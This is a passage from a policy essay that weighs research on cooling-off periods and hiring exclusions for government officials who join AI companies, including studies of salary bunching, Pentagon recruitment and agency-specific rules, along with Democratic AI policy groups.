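If the limits on leaving for industry are too strict, good candidates may never enter government. Kalmenovitz, Vij and Xiao (2023), in *Closing the Revolving Door*, found a way to measure how much officials care about these limits while still in office. The one-year cooling-off period applies only once an official's pay reaches a certain threshold. As far as the researchers know, crossing that threshold changes nothing else about the official's position. Officials who hope to move to industry therefore have a reason to earn slightly less than the threshold, and if many do, an unusual number of salaries should fall just below it.

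The researchers obtained payroll records for 23.2 million people who worked for the federal government between 2004 and 2021. They found clear clusters at 13 agencies, including the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which insures bank deposits. They estimate that 32% of regulators at these agencies held their pay down to avoid the limit, some by passing up promotions, and gave up about $7,000 a year, or 5% of the average salary. The estimate comes from people whose pay was fairly near the limit, most of them high-ranking. It is strong evidence that the prospect of an outside job affects officials long before they leave.

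The same 13 agencies also imposed 51% fewer paperwork rules than other agencies and were 24.5% less likely to make progress on new rules. Kalmenovitz and colleagues take this as a sign of leniency towards future employers, though they acknowledge that these agencies differ from others in many ways that could also explain it. Duchin and colleagues, by contrast, found stricter regulation under agency heads who had moved between business and government.

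Kalmenovitz and colleagues then built a mathematical model to estimate what would happen if Congress changed the cooling-off period. Extending it from one year to two would reduce leniency by 2.7% and modestly reduce recruitment. Abolishing it would increase recruitment by 0.1% and leniency by 3%. If these estimates are roughly right, cooling-off periods have little effect on recruitment and reduce leniency only slightly. A longer period would also give officials more reason to keep their pay low enough to avoid the restriction.

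Top appointees cannot avoid the limit that way, because it applies to everyone on the Executive Schedule, whatever they earn. The 13 agencies also differ from the places where most of the AI hires had worked. They tend to be independent regulators that issue rules without White House review, and their officials deal constantly with an industry that pays well.

Levine and colleagues looked for effects on recruitment at the Pentagon, which is closer to Baker and Katrina Mulligan's field. They found no consistent sign in personnel data that stricter limits made senior people leave sooner, and no data that could link the limits to hiring. But their interviews provided relatively strong anecdotal evidence that the rules put off civilians whom the Pentagon wanted for political and specialist posts. Former officials have an interest in looser rules, which is a reason to discount their accounts somewhat,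 but they would also know if colleagues had turned down jobs.

Both studies concern limits of a year or two on lobbying. Dardari's exclusion would last longer and be a harsher penalty, since it would close off the best government jobs to anyone who had taken a disqualifying job outside government. Some officials would respond by refusing to work for AI companies, as Dardari hopes. Other people would expect to want such a job one day and might see no point in starting a government career. Neither study shows how many people would respond in each way.

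Exclusion has one advantage over a cooling-off period. If AI companies hire former Biden officials partly because they may return to power, a credible promise not to reappoint them would immediately make them less valuable to the companies. But the promise would have to come from someone likely to win the Democratic nomination, not from a watchdog group.

### Judging people by their record

Some of the people Dardari would exclude want stricter rules. Chhabra argues for export controls, and POGO notes that some AI companies favour more oversight. Dardari gives Anthropic no credit for this. The analysis mentions the company's reputation as the ethical alternative to its competitors and adds, "It is anything but." The evidence is mostly that Anthropic lobbies, hires and donates as OpenAI does. That is a fair answer to anyone who thinks Anthropic is above politics, but it does not show that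 a particular former employee would be lenient toward the industry.

The group's writers have made exceptions before based on a person's record in office, as they did for Ron Klain. Under the same test, a transition team would look at what Chhabra did about export controls, who gained from it and whether his views changed when Anthropic began to pay him. This takes more work than checking a list and is easier to manipulate, since a president who wants to appoint someone can usually find something to praise in their record.

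Eckstein and colleagues object that section 207 treats officials from every executive agency alike and varies the limits only by seniority, although the moves people make after leaving differ greatly by agency. Among the former officials they found at S&P 500 companies, those from the Federal Reserve had joined their current company an average of 3.7 years after leaving government, compared with 13.5 years for those from the Justice Department. They propose longer cooling-off periods for officials from the agencies that cause most concern, and special limits on people who join companies in the sector they used to regulate. They also think the rules should depend on the job a person takes, and that agencies should collect data on where their former staff go.

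For AI, such rules might place a long restriction on an official who had tested models or designed chip controls and then joined a developer to work on policy. They might place no special restriction on Steven Schram, who went from the State Department to a child safety project at Meta. This approach seems to fit the risks better than a single rule for everyone in the tracker.

Eckstein and colleagues suggest that the strictest rules may be justified for the agencies people leave most often, but a large number of departures alone is not evidence of harm. They admit that it is too early for firm conclusions about which sectors suffer. Their data cover only large listed companies, so they leave out OpenAI and Anthropic.

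Pentagon officials already face special restrictions, and Levine and colleagues concluded that the overlapping rules there confuse the people who have to follow them. They also saw no strong reason to treat defense officials more strictly than officials elsewhere whose decisions are worth as much to companies. Rules that varied by agency, sector and job title would cause even more confusion unless Congress wrote them much more clearly than the McCain limits.

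### Influence without office

People whom a Democratic president refused to appoint could still help write the party's AI policy. Several groups are competing to do that before the 2028 election. One is the American Innovation Policy Forum, which Alex Roark founded in July 2026 with support from other Obama and Biden alumni. According to Axios, it planned to hold listening sessions around the country, use them to develop recommendations, and have its fellows brief lawmakers starting in autumn 2026.

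Roark and Dardari start from similar complaints. Dardari writes about dry wells in Georgia. Roark writes about Utah, where the governor asked people to save water during a heat wave in the same month that a company proposed a huge data center. The company scaled it back after local opposition. But Roark wants to consult communities earlier and create a national framework for AI, while Dardari wants Democrats to fight the industry. A "national framework" could mean setting a minimum standard that states may exceed, or preempting state laws, as OpenAI has lobbied for.

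The Revolving Door Project seems to have recognised that people can have influence without holding office. Jay Carney, whom Clarke profiled for the project in October 2026, left government years before Biden became president and so could not appear in the tracker. Carney is now an investor, and his profile is listed under government affairs and state-level action as well as government experience. An investor can advise Democratic politicians without being appointed to anything, and no cooling-off period or hiring policy would stop him.
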